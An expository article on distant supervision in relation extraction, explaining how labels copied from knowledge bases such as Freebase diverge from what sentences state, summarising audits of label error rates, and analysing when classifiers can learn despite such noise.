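# Knowledge-base facts as stand-ins for what a sentence says: proxy errors in dataset labels and in the classifiers trained on them

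## What does a label taken from a knowledge base record?

Relation extraction is the task of finding which relation, if any, a text states between two named entities, such as that a person founded a company or that a city lies in a country. Programs learn the task from labeled sentences. Writing the labels by hand is slow and expensive, so since the late 1990s researchers have often produced them automatically through distant supervision, in which they look up the two entities in a database of known facts and copy whatever relation they find there. The database records facts about the world, not what a particular sentence says, so a copied label can be true of the two entities but wrong about the sentence.

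*Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) contains two sentences about Roger McNamee and Elevation Partners. One describes the firm as a private equity group "founded by Roger McNamee". The other, from a 2007 New York Times article, calls McNamee "a managing director at Elevation Partners". McNamee co-founded the firm, and a database that lists this fact will give both sentences the label "founded". The label is right for the first sentence, but the second gives only McNamee's job, and some managing directors never founded anything. A program trained on both sentences may learn to count "a managing director at" as evidence of founding, and then wrongly label a director who joined a company years after it opened as a founder.

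### How the labelling works

The procedure needs a large body of text and a knowledge base, which is a database that stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity. A typical triple is "Golden Gate Park, location, San Francisco" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Information Extraction*).

First, a named entity tagger marks the names of people, organisations and places in the text. For each sentence that contains two names, a program then checks whether the knowledge base has a fact about that pair. Riedel and colleagues did this by matching the words in the text against the standard names in Freebase, a large public knowledge base. This kind of string matching is quick, but it cannot distinguish two people who share a name. If the pair has an entry, the program copies the relation onto the sentence, or onto the whole "bag" of sentences that mention the pair.

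A classifier also needs examples of unrelated pairs. If two entities appear together in a sentence but the knowledge base has no entry for the pair, the program labels them as unrelated. These pairs far outnumber the listed ones, so researchers keep only a sample. Riedel and colleagues generally kept 10%. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) kept 1% in an earlier, influential system, described in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*. They knew that some of the sampled pairs might be related but missing from Freebase, and expected the effect on the classifier to be small on average.

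No one checks what the sentence says about the two names, so the method takes little work, but the label can also fail to match the sentence.

### From yeast proteins to Freebase

The idea of taking labels from a knowledge base came from molecular biology. According to Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*, Mark Craven and Johan Kumlien used the Yeast Protein Database in 1999 to label PubMed abstracts with a single relation, the part of the cell where a protein is found.

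Ten years later Mintz and colleagues applied the approach to general knowledge on a much larger scale. They were motivated by the small size of the hand-labelled datasets of the time. The standard ACE collections, produced by a US government programme, held about 17,000 labelled relation instances. Freebase held 116 million, covering 7,300 relations among 9 million entities. Its contents came from Wikipedia's fact boxes, specialist databases on music and companies, and volunteer editors. After removing nameless and uninteresting entities and keeping only the largest relations, the team had 1.8 million facts about 940,000 entities, spread over 102 relations. For text they used 1.2 million Wikipedia articles, two thirds for training and the rest for testing.

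The system turned each sentence into patterns. A pattern might combine a person's name, the words "was born in" and a place name, sometimes with a word or two on either side. Other patterns used the grammatical path connecting the two names, which helps when a long aside separates a film from its director. Two patterns counted as the same only if every part matched. There was so much text that even patterns this narrow recurred, and a logistic regression classifier learned a weight for each.

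The system pooled the patterns from all the sentences that mentioned a pair and gave the pool one label, instead of treating each sentence as a separate training example. Mintz and colleagues defended this choice with two sentences about *Saving Private Ryan*. One calls it Steven Spielberg's film, which could also mean that he wrote or produced it. The other says that Spielberg directed it but not that it is a film, and people also direct government agencies. Together, the two sentences establish that Spielberg directed a film, which neither does alone.

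Pooling also brings in sentences that contribute very little. Freebase lists Nantes as a place in France, so a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France adds its patterns to the training data for the "contains" relation. Mintz and colleagues, who gave this example, expected that over enough text, useful patterns such as "the capital of" would recur and outweigh the accidental ones.

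The method worked fairly well. The system built by Mintz and colleagues extracted 10,000 facts that were not in its training data, with a precision of 67.6%, based on human judgments of samples from the ten relations it predicted most often. The choice of text probably helped. Mintz and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its sentences tend to state facts that newspaper articles leave out, and because much of Freebase came from Wikipedia. A fact listed in Freebase is therefore more likely than usual to be stated in the accompanying Wikipedia text. Riedel and colleagues kept Freebase but used New York Times articles, which Freebase was not drawn from, and found that the labels were wrong more often.

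Freebase is no longer a live service. Google's *Announcement* (2014) set out a plan to make it read-only and to point developers towards Wikidata, a similar public knowledge base. Google closed the last programming interfaces in May 2016 but left the data available for download, as Douglas (2016) told users in *So long and thanks for all the data!* Anyone who labels text with Freebase today is therefore using data that stopped changing about a decade ago.

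Researchers continued to use the method after the database was gone. In *HeRE*, Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026) used it to build a Hebrew dataset from Wikidata and Hebrew Wikipedia. They matched entities through Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which lead to specific Wikidata entries and so avoid the ambiguity of shared names. This gave them 3.1 million candidate pairs of a passage and a fact, across 1,137 relations. Most of their work went into testing ways to find the pairs in which the passage asserts the fact.

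### "Might express" and "all sentences express"

Mintz and colleagues stated the assumption behind their system cautiously. They wrote that if two entities participate in a relation, any sentence containing both "might express that relation". Elsewhere in the paper, they made the slightly stronger claim that such a sentence is "likely to express that relation in some way".

A year later, Riedel and colleagues restated the assumption much more strongly, as "all sentences that mention these two entities express that relation". This became the usual version. A survey by Aydar, Bozal and Ozbay (2020), *Neural relation extraction*, attributes it to Mintz and colleagues.

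The two wordings make different claims. "Might" is compatible with almost any rate of error, so a classifier's designer should expect misleading sentences and weigh the evidence accordingly. "All" is a factual claim that a person can test by reading a sample of sentences, and one sentence that calls McNamee a managing director is enough to refute it. On the weaker reading, the label belongs to the pair, so "founded" is accurate for McNamee and Elevation Partners, whereas on the stronger reading it belongs to every sentence that names them.

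The restatement was too strong as a report of what Mintz and colleagues believed, since they said that any individual sentence may give an incorrect cue. It is more accurate as a description of how their system used the data, because every sentence that mentioned a listed pair contributed its patterns to the positive example, and the labelling did not mark any of those sentences as irrelevant. When a bag holds only one sentence, the two readings are hard to tell apart, because a label on the pair is in practice a label on that sentence.

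Riedel and colleagues wanted to replace the strong assumption with a weaker one, that at least one sentence in the bag expresses the relation. They hedged even this, writing that at least one sentence "might" do so. A newspaper can mention two people a dozen times without reporting that they are married.

### The knowledge base, the world and the sentence

For a pair of entities, a relation and a sentence, let K be 1 if the knowledge base lists the fact, W be 1 if the fact holds in the world, and S be 1 if the sentence expresses the relation. Each is 0 otherwise. Distant supervision uses K as the label. K and W concern the pair, so they stay the same across sentences, while S can change from one sentence to the next.

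S is the hardest of the three to determine, because a sentence can imply a relation without stating it. Keinan and colleagues count a passage as positive if it "explicitly or clearly implicitly asserts" the relation. By that test, the managing director sentence is negative, because it makes founding somewhat more likely but does not assert it. Reasonable annotators could disagree about the example of Spielberg's film.

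Ritter and colleagues built a similar model, with one variable for whether a fact is in the database and another for whether the text mentions it. They pointed out that both depend heavily on whether the fact is true. True facts have some chance of getting into a database and some chance of getting into print, while false ones mostly get into neither. K works as a stand-in for S because both depend on W, so they tend to agree even though nobody consulted the sentence when adding the fact to the database.

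The table shows how the three can combine. The first example, in which a professor named John McNamara is missing from a small made-up database of employers, comes from Ritter and colleagues. The last three examples are invented.

| Sentence and relation | K | W | S | Is K right about the world? | Is K right about the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation Partners, "founded by Roger McNamee" (founded) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
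| McNamee, "a managing director at Elevation Partners" (founded) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No, a false positive label |
| McNamara, a professor at Washington State University (employer) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | No, a false negative label |
| McNamara gives a talk at Washington State University (employer) | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A news report credits the wrong person with founding a company (founded) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No, a false negative label |
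| An engineer sues a former employer that the knowledge base still lists (employer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No, a false positive label |

The last two columns often disagree, so whether a label is an error depends on what the label is for.

Someone who wants to fill a database cares about W. In Jurafsky and Martin's airline example, the aim is to discover that Ryanair has a hub at Charleroi, and it does not matter how many times the system discovers it. Riedel and colleagues saw advantages in this version of the task: many applications need only the facts, a system can combine evidence from several places in the text, and lists of related pairs are much easier to get than annotated sentences. For filling a database, "founded" is the right label for McNamee and Elevation Partners, regardless of what the newspaper printed about them.

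S matters to someone who wants to know what a document says, such as a lawyer who needs the passage that supports a claim or a historian comparing what two newspapers reported. For them, the managing director sentence is mislabelled. They should extract the false claim from the news report that names the wrong founder, while someone compiling a database should keep that claim out.

The two tasks also require a classifier to learn different things. Suppose that people described as managing directors turn out to be founders more often than other employees do. A classifier that estimates W should then give the phrase some positive weight, while one that reports S should give it none. Training on K encourages the classifier to give the phrase weight. This is harmless as long as everyone understands the output as a guess about the world, but it can mislead someone who takes the output as a report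 of what the text says.

But even database builders cannot ignore S altogether. They run an extractor to find facts that the knowledge base lacks, and the text is the main evidence for those facts. If the extractor has learned to treat "managing director" as stronger evidence of founding than it is, it will add people as founders of companies they did not found.

It might seem that a better knowledge base would solve the problem. Imagine one with no gaps and no mistakes, so that K equals W for every pair. The chance that a positive label is right about its sentence would then be

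P(S = 1 | K = 1) = P(S = 1 | W = 1),

which is the share of sentences about truly related pairs that actually state the relation. That share depends on how people write, and no amount of work on the database will change it. A complete knowledge base would correct the false negative label on McNamara the professor. But it would also put "employer" on the sentence about McNamara's talk, which had the right label only because the fact was missing. Filling the gaps in a knowledge base can therefore create new false positive labels while it removes false negative ones.

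A classifier trained on these labels is rewarded for matching K, even where K differs from S. This can be compared to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it.

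## How, and how often, does the label disagree with the sentence?

A label copied from a knowledge base can be wrong because the database lists a fact that is no longer true or omits one that is true, because the program looks up the wrong entity, or because the writer names two related people without mentioning how they are related. Researchers have counted these errors by hand several times, mostly in the same collection of New York Times articles, and their counts differ a lot.

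### Where the errors come from

In the simplest error, the label is a true fact that the sentence doesn't state. *Deep Neural Networks for Relation Extraction* (Nayak, 2020) gives the example "Barack Obama visited Hawaii". The knowledge base correctly lists Hawaii as Obama's place of birth, so the sentence gets the label "birth place". The names match the right entities, but the sentence only mentions a visit.

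A sentence can also state a relation that its label omits. Another of Nayak's sentences gives a politician's birthplace as the village of Karkuli, in West Bengal, but the knowledge base doesn't link the village to the state, so the program labels the pair "no relation". *False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) describes a sentence about China appointing Donald Tsang as Hong Kong's chief executive. It had the label "top employee or member" but not "employee or member", although the first implies the second.

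Dates cause errors too, because a plain triple has no date. Riedel and colleagues matched a December 2009 copy of Freebase with news articles from 2005 to 2007. If a 2009 database lists Barack Obama as president of the United States, a 2006 sentence about his travels around the United States will get that label, although he was still a senator. A 2006 database matched with later news would have the opposite fault, since it would lack the fact that the news reports.

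A sentence can also name both entities and use the words for a relation without asserting it. The invented sentence "Conspiracy theorists insist that Barack Obama was not born in Hawaii" names a listed pair and includes the phrase "born in", but it reports someone else's denial. A plot summary in which John Lennon survives the shooting and dies of old age in New York would get the label "place of death" because he did die in that city, but the death it describes is fictional. None of the counts below separates out denials, reported claims and fiction, so they do not show how common these are.

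Other errors come from mistaking what a name refers to. "Jordan" may be a country, a river or a surname, and *Towards DS-NER* (2025), which deals with automatic labels for names rather than relations, includes an example in which one of two mentions of "Jordan" gets the wrong label. In *Towards Accurate Distant Supervision for Relational Facts Extraction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2013) treated entities of the wrong type as a separate problem from sentences that don't express the relation. A "director of film" relation needs a director and a film, so a sentence in which either name refers to something else is not a good example of it. They argued that a model would struggle to detect such mismatches from the relation labels alone, and trained a separate program on Wikipedia's links to check entity types.

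Stricter matching can remove most false positive labels, but it can also add false negatives. *Simple Large-scale Relation Extraction from Unstructured Text* (2018) reports a manual check of 1,000 examples labelled by two methods. An older method produced 67% false positives and 3% false negatives. A method that used a separate list of names for each page produced 1% false positives and 39% false negatives. In most of those false negatives, the knowledge base listed the pair under "subclass of", which the researchers counted as a different relation. When they used Wikidata instead, the false negative rate was 5%.

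Finally, one pair can have several relations. Steve Jobs both founded Apple and ran it, so a program that copies every listed relation will put both labels on every sentence about Jobs and Apple. Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations*, found that 18.3% of the Freebase facts that matched sentences in the 2007 New York Times overlapped in this way. The worst case was "administrative divisions", which links a country to its provinces or states. Only 0.2% of the 424 sentences that matched an "administrative divisions" fact expressed that relation. Almost every pair with it also had the relation "contains", which writers were much more likely to express.

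### The 2010 audit

Riedel and colleagues checked how often a sentence about a listed pair fails to express the listed relation. For each of three common relations, they sampled 100 sentences from Wikipedia and 100 from the New York Times. The table gives the percentage of sentences that did not express the relation.

| Source of the sentences | Nationality | Place of birth | Contains | Average of the three |
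|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 38% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Wikipedia | 20% | 20% | 10% | about 17% |

The paper's introduction gives the Wikipedia average as 13%, which does not match the paper's table. The introduction describes the average as covering the same three relations, so 13% is probably an error.

Riedel and colleagues attributed the gap between the two sources to their different purposes. People usually live in the country where they are citizens and take part in events there, so a news report of those events will name both the person and the country. Most readers care about the event rather than anyone's nationality, so the reporter has no reason to mention it. An encyclopedia article about a person is expected to give their citizenship, but it may not mention the country much after that unless the person held political office.

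The origin of the database also affects how often the label and the sentence disagree. Much of Freebase came from Wikipedia's fact boxes, and editors who thought a fact important enough for the box probably also put it in the article beside it. Freebase has no similar connection to newspaper articles.

The audit's small samples of 100 leave a margin of error of about six to ten percentage points on each figure, although the results for all three relations are in the same direction. Riedel and colleagues did not publish instructions for judging the sentences or a measure of how often two readers agreed. They also read only sentences about listed pairs, so the audit could not find relations that the text states but Freebase lacks.

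### Later counts of the same newspaper

Two later teams checked labels in the New York Times data that Riedel and colleagues had released. Hoffmann and colleagues sampled sentences for each of the ten most frequent relations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020) read many more sentences for *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, in which they built the NYT-H dataset from NYT10, the standard benchmark version of the data. Another team re-annotated NYT10 in 2021.

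For NYT-H, annotators labelled 10,065 sentences by answering yes or no to whether each one expressed the relation that distant supervision had assigned. Zhu and colleagues considered it too difficult for annotators to choose among more than 50 relations. Two people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.753, usually considered substantial.

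After dropping some rare relations and those with no "yes", Zhu and colleagues had 9,955 sentences covering 21 relations. Of these, 5,202 (52%) expressed the assigned relation. The share was 79% for the company a person works for, but 8% for a country's capital. Writers often mention Paris and France together without saying that Paris is the capital.

The three teams' results for the relations in the 2010 audit are below, again as the percentage of New York Times sentences that did not express the relation.

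| Relation | Riedel and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 59% | 35% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 88% | 91% |
| Contains | 20% | 49% | 38% |

The difference for place of birth is far too large to be chance. Stricter reading might explain part of it, but Zhu and colleagues were no stricter than Riedel and colleagues about nationality. The teams may also have sampled different parts of the newspaper. The two later counts draw on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, a figure near 90% is the better estimate for the birthplace labels in this benchmark, because Zhu and colleagues read 383 such sentences and had at least two people judge each one.

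NYT-H also tests the at-least-once assumption, which requires only one sentence in a bag to express the listed relation. In Zhu and colleagues' test set, no sentence expressed the relation in 1,458 of the 3,735 combinations of a bag and a relation, or 39%. This weaker assumption is safer than assuming that every sentence expresses the relation, but it still fails often in news text.

In the yes-or-no design, a "no" shows that the label is wrong but not which relation, if any, the sentence expresses. Zhu and colleagues also did not check the 550,720 examples labelled "no relation", so their claim that the test set has no false positives or false negatives can hold only for the sentences their annotators read.

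### What a crowd found

Dumitrache and colleagues took 2,500 automatically labelled sentences from a 2013 US government evaluation of information extraction and asked 15 paid workers to read each one. The workers picked every relation that applied from a list of 16, or "none". For each sentence, the researchers gave every relation a score between 0 and 1 based on how many workers had chosen it, and counted the relation as expressed if its score reached 0.5.

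Error rates, calculated on half of the sentences, varied widely between relations. For "origin" and "place of death", more than 90% of the positive labels were wrong. Many of these sentences named a person and a place where, according to Freebase, the person had both lived and died. One described a film loosely based on the lives of Mozart and Salieri, who lived in Vienna. It was labeled both "place of residence" and "place of death", but the workers gave the first label a score of 0.865 and the second 0.074.

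To see how strongly one label predicted another, Dumitrache and colleagues used a measure called causal power. For relations i and j it is

[P(j | i) − P(j | not i)] / [1 − P(j | not i)].

Causal power is 0 if relation i makes no difference to the chance of relation j, and 1 if i guarantees j. Residence had a causal power of 0.45 over death in the automatic labels and −0.10 in the workers' labels. The link between living in a place and dying there came from the database and hardly appeared in the sentences.

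The rates for individual relations are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers acknowledged that place-of-death labels were scarce, so the figure of more than 90% rests on few examples. They also called the 0.5 cut-off "rather arbitrary". A sentence about Osama bin Laden moving from Saudi Arabia to Sudan scored 0.3 for "origin", so the label counts as a false positive even though a sizeable minority of workers chose that relation.

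### Counting both kinds of error

To find relations that the database missed, someone has to read sentences that have no positive label. In *Filling Knowledge Base Gaps for Distant Supervision of Relation Extraction*, Xu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013) read 1,834 sentences from the 2006 New York Times, each containing two entities, and checked them for 50 common Freebase relations.

Of the 133 sentences that expressed one of the relations, Freebase covered 32 and missed 101, or about three quarters. It also produced false positive labels on 2.7% of all the sentences, or about 50, so about six in ten positive labels were wrong. Missing labels are also a problem in other collections, including DocRED, a set of labelled Wikipedia documents.

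Even so, the labels were right for about 92% of the sentences, because most sentences express none of the 50 relations and Freebase lists none for them. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would greatly overstate the labels' accuracy on the sentences that matter most in training.

The errors also cluster around particular phrases. *Reducing Wrong Labels in Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (Takamatsu, Sato and Nakagawa, 2012) matched Freebase with Wikipedia and recorded how often each phrase linking two names came with each label. More than 6% of sentences saying that a person "moved to" a place had the label "place of death". The label "place of birth" applied to 32.7% of the pairs linked by "native of", which expresses the relation, and to 34.4% of the pairs linked by "family moved from", which does not. Ranking the two phrases by these shares would put the wrong one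 first. The share for "family moved from" is probably so high because families often move away from the town where a child was born.

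## When can a classifier learn the right thing from wrong labels?

A classifier can learn to recognise a relation from labels that are often wrong, as long as the errors have little to do with how the sentence is worded. If a knowledge base missed 30% of the foundings that newspapers report, regardless of wording, a classifier trained on its labels would give lower scores to all sentences that report foundings but would still rank sentences correctly. But the errors of a real knowledge base cluster around particular phrases and pairs of names, which can make the ranking wrong.

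### What the classifier estimates

Take a single relation, such as founding, and let x be whatever the classifier receives as input, for example the words between the two names. As before, S is 1 if the sentence expresses the relation and K is 1 if the knowledge base lists it. Three probabilities matter:

- η(x) = P(S = 1 | x), the chance that a sentence with this input expresses the relation
- a(x) = P(K = 0 | S = 1, x), the chance of a negative label when the sentence does express it
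- b(x) = P(K = 1 | S = 0, x), the chance of a positive label when the sentence does not

The rate b is the share of non-expressing sentences that get a positive label. Most audits report a different figure. Riedel and colleagues, for example, measured the share of positive labels that were wrong. The two can differ widely. In the sentences that Xu and colleagues read, about six in ten positive labels were wrong, but b was only about 3%, because so many non-expressing sentences had no positive label.

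During training, a program adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty for disagreeing with the labels. In logistic regression, if a share p of the sentences with input x have positive labels, an output of q costs on average

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for x is therefore the share of positive labels, P(K = 1 | x). The penalty doesn't involve S at all.

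A positive label can come about in two ways. Either the sentence expresses the relation and the knowledge base lists it, or the sentence doesn't express it and the knowledge base lists it anyway. Adding the two gives

P(K = 1 | x) = (1 − a(x)) η(x) + b(x) (1 − η(x)) = b(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) η(x).

*Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2018) derived the same formula for binary labels, whatever the source of the errors. The classifier estimates the left-hand side of the formula, but finding out what the text states requires η(x).

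### Errors at a constant rate

The simplest case is one where a and b are the same for every input and add up to less than 1. The output then rises in a straight line with η. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it is 0.1 + 0.6η:

| Chance that the sentence expresses the relation (η) | Classifier's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

The sentences stay in the right order, and only the threshold has to change. A sentence is more likely than not to express the relation when η is above 0.5, which corresponds to an output above 0.4. The usual threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject sentences with η between 0.5 and about 0.67. If a and b added up to 1, every sentence would get the same output, and if their sum were greater than 1, the order would be reversed.

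Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that the right threshold in this constant case is (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.4 here. They also showed how to make this correction during training, by weighting mistakes on positive and negative labels differently. With the right weights, the weighted error on the noisy labels is a linear function of the true error, so the same classifier minimises both. The weights depend on a single number, which can be tuned without knowing a and b. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

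When the labels come from a knowledge base, the right threshold may be far below 0.5. Freebase missed about 76% of the sentences that Xu and colleagues found to express a relation. If that rate for a and the 3% for b applied equally to all sentences, the classifier's outputs would range from about 0.03 to 0.24. The right threshold would then be near 0.135, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject every sentence.

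Keeping only a sample of the unrelated pairs moves the threshold again, because removing negative labels raises every output. Keeping one negative in ten multiplies the odds of a positive label by ten, so a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.87. The ranking stays the same because the sampling depends only on K, but the classifier's raw output is not the probability that the sentence expresses the relation.

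Errors at a constant rate also increase the amount of data needed. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a 1988 result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird for the case where every label has the same chance r of being flipped. A classifier's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is then r + (1 − 2r) times its true error rate. At r = 0.2, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong 15% of the time disagrees with 29%. The better classifier still disagrees less, but by six percentage points instead of ten, so it takes more examples to tell them apart. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)², so it is almost three times as large at r = 0.2 as with correct labels, and 25 times as large at r = 0.4.

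### Errors that follow the wording

When a and b vary with the input, researchers call the noise feature-dependent or instance-dependent. The made-up numbers below show how this noise can break the order.

A newspaper archive contains 2,000 sentences in which the phrase "director at" links a person and a company. The phrase never means that the person founded the company, but for 500 of the sentences, the knowledge base happens to list the person as a founder of the company. For this phrase η = 0 and b = 0.25, so the classifier outputs 0.25.

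Other sentences say that a person "launched" a company, and this wording always states the relation. Many of these companies are small or new, and the knowledge base lists only 20% of the pairs. Here η = 1 and a = 0.8, so the output is 0.20.

"Director at", which never states founding, ranks above "launched", which always does, so no threshold can accept "launched" without also accepting "director at". The same reversal occurs in real data. Among the phrases that Takamatsu and colleagues counted in Wikipedia, "family moved from" ranks slightly above "native of" as a sign of someone's birthplace.

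More data of the same kind makes the reversal more certain. With only 20 independently drawn sentences for each phrase, "launched" would get the higher estimate by luck more than a quarter of the time. With 2,000 for each, that would happen less than once in ten thousand tries. The estimates converge to 0.25 and 0.20, the true rates at which the knowledge base lists the pair.

A more complete knowledge base would help in this example. If it listed every founder, "launched" would rise to 1, assuming the newspaper was accurate, while "director at" would rise only to the true share of founders among the directors. But completeness doesn't guarantee that ambiguous phrases are ranked correctly. Suppose a phrase expresses founding half the time and otherwise links people to companies they had no part in founding. It would score 0.5 and rank below a phrase that never expresses founding but links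 founders to their companies 60% of the time.

Keeping a(x) + b(x) below 1 for each input separately does not guarantee that the order is preserved. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses this condition to ensure that the label stays informative about the truth at every input. It means that, among sentences with the same wording, those that express the relation are more likely to have a positive label than those that don't. Ranking "launched" against "director at" requires comparing sentences with different wording, which the condition does not cover.

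Menon and colleagues showed that, even when the error rate varies between inputs, the best classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones if errors in both directions are equally likely at each input and always have a probability below 50%. Under these conditions, the more likely label at each input stays the same, although its majority may shrink more at some inputs than at others. This uneven shrinkage can change how inputs rank by their probability of a positive label. In one of their examples, the error rate at each input is half the probability that its clean label is positive. An input where that probability is 75% then gets a positive label 56% of the time, while one where it is 95% gets a positive label only 52% of the time.

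They also found a kind of feature-dependent noise that does preserve the ranking. Roughly, errors must become rarer as the true answer gets clearer, with a further condition on how the two error rates differ. This reasonably describes human annotators, who mostly make mistakes on hard cases. Other work on feature-dependent noise considers similar cases. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) attributes the noise to difficult, ambiguous or degraded inputs, and a common example is a doctor misreading a blurry X-ray.

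Neither guarantee fits distant supervision well. No one reads the sentence when assigning the label, so how hard it is to read doesn't affect whether the label is wrong. In the example, 80% of the labels for "launched" are wrong, even though any reader can see that the word states a founding. That error rate is also well above the one-half limit in the first guarantee.

### Labels fixed by the names

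So far x has been the wording alone. Most sentences also show the classifier the two names, and this changes the formula completely.

K depends only on the pair of entities, so every sentence about McNamee and Elevation Partners gets the same label, whether it reports the founding, a lawsuit or a lunch. Once x includes the names, K no longer depends on S, so a positive label is equally likely whether or not the sentence expresses the relation:

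P(K = 1 | S = 1, x) = P(K = 1 | S = 0, x), or 1 − a(x) = b(x).

So a(x) + b(x) is 1, which makes the factor in front of η(x) zero, and the formula no longer depends on what the sentence expresses. The best output is 1 for every sentence with a listed pair and 0 for every sentence with an unlisted pair. None of the guarantees above applies, because they all need the sum to be below 1.

A program could therefore reproduce every training label from a list of the pairs, without access to the rest of the text. This holds whether the labels are on single sentences or whole bags, because a bag also has one pair and one label. If string matching doesn't distinguish two people with the same name, the list has to contain the strings instead of the entities.

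This shows what is enough to fit the labels, not what a given classifier will do. A simple model whose inputs are phrases and grammatical patterns cannot memorize the names, but a large neural network can. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that such networks can fit their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. How far a network relies on names will depend on its size, how often each pair recurs and when training stops.

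A memorised list is also useless for a pair that was not in the training data. To label new pairs, a classifier needs features that they share with the training pairs. It could use the wording, since "founded by" does predict that a pair is listed, or the types of entity. A person and a city are more likely to be linked by birth than by founding, and a classifier can learn this without using the verb. This shortcut can work well on new pairs from the same knowledge base, and researchers have measured how much trained extractors depend on it.

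### What hiding the names changes

An obvious remedy is to replace the names with blanks, so that the classifier receives only "X, a managing director at Y". The sentence about McNamee then reads the same as one about a director who founded nothing, but their labels differ, so no classifier can match both. The best possible output is the share of such sentences that have a positive label, and the formula applies again with x as the wording alone. The sum of a and b can again be below 1, and what the sentence expresses can affect the output.

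For the order to be safe, though, a and b must also be constant, or close to it. They are constant if the wording and the pair are independent given S. Among sentences that express founding, the choice of phrase must not help predict whether the knowledge base lists the pair, and the same must be true among sentences that don't express it.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied this kind of independence in classifying web pages. They used two views of each page, the words on it and the words in links that point to it. They proved that if the two views are independent given the right answer, even a weak predictor based on one view can provide training labels for the other. The predictor makes many mistakes, but for a learner using the other view they amount to constant noise, which more data can overcome. Distant supervision would fit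 this scheme if the name lookup counted as the weak predictor and the sentence's wording as the second view.

Blum and Mitchell thought the assumption somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write the page and the links to it, but added that their own theorem made it seem less plausible. It is harder to defend for names and wording, because reporters choose words to suit the people and companies they are writing about. They call someone a director because the person holds that job, as founders often do. They report that someone "launched" a company when it is new, which is also when a knowledge base is least likely to list it.

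Hiding the names therefore prevents memorisation but doesn't change the example of the two phrases. "Director at" still scores 0.25 and "launched" 0.20, because those scores depend only on the wording.

Replacing the names with blanks may not fully hide them. If each blank carries a tag such as "person" or "city", the classifier can still use the entity types. Without the tags, it loses information that a careful reader would want, since "X's Y" could describe a director's film or a mayor's city. Other words in the sentence may also identify the pair, such as the name of a company's best-known product.

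### Can more data average the errors away?

There is good evidence that large datasets can overcome a great deal of label noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks were still more than 90% accurate. A network trained with ten random labels for each correct one sorted small photographs into ten classes with 85% accuracy.

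This works because random errors are spread across the classes and mostly cancel out, while correct labels all indicate the right class. It still requires enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues acknowledged that in their experiments a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the image itself. They also tried errors that favoured particular wrong classes, and found that the networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most likely by at least a small margin. "Launched" doesn't meet this condition, because its most likely label is the wrong one.

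Theoretical work supports this. Priebe and colleagues proved that certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, when errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes, this holds for any error rate below 90%. With two classes, such as "expresses founding" and "doesn't", the limit is 50%, because every error falls in the same wrong class. The proof does not cover less regular noise, for which they conjectured that corrective methods that use the noisy data would do better than those that ignore it.

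Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, covered the feature-dependent case. If the best classifier for the noisy labels and the best classifier for the true ones disagree on a share ε of the data, then in the worst case a two-class learner's expected error stays at least ε/2 above the best possible, no matter how many noisy examples it has. Training on the labels as if they were correct comes close to this limit, so without further information or assumptions, no other method can improve much on the worst case.

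The share ε can be much smaller than the share of wrong labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues tested this on a set of photographs, about 40% of which people had labeled wrongly. They estimated that the most likely label was wrong for no more than about 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on these labels, using image features that another network had already learned, was 95.7% accurate. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a classifier can learn, because a 40% error rate may be nearly harmless if the mistakes are scattered, while a much lower one may do lasting damage if they fall on the same phrases.

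Averaging also requires the errors to differ from one label to the next. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) describes a test in which researchers corrupted the same labels ten times in networks of linked items. Noise that depended only on the class was spread evenly over the items in that class. Feature-dependent noise, which they generated with a language model, repeatedly affected the same items. A knowledge base is an extreme case, because it always produces the same label for the same sentence and for any other sentence about the same pair of entities.

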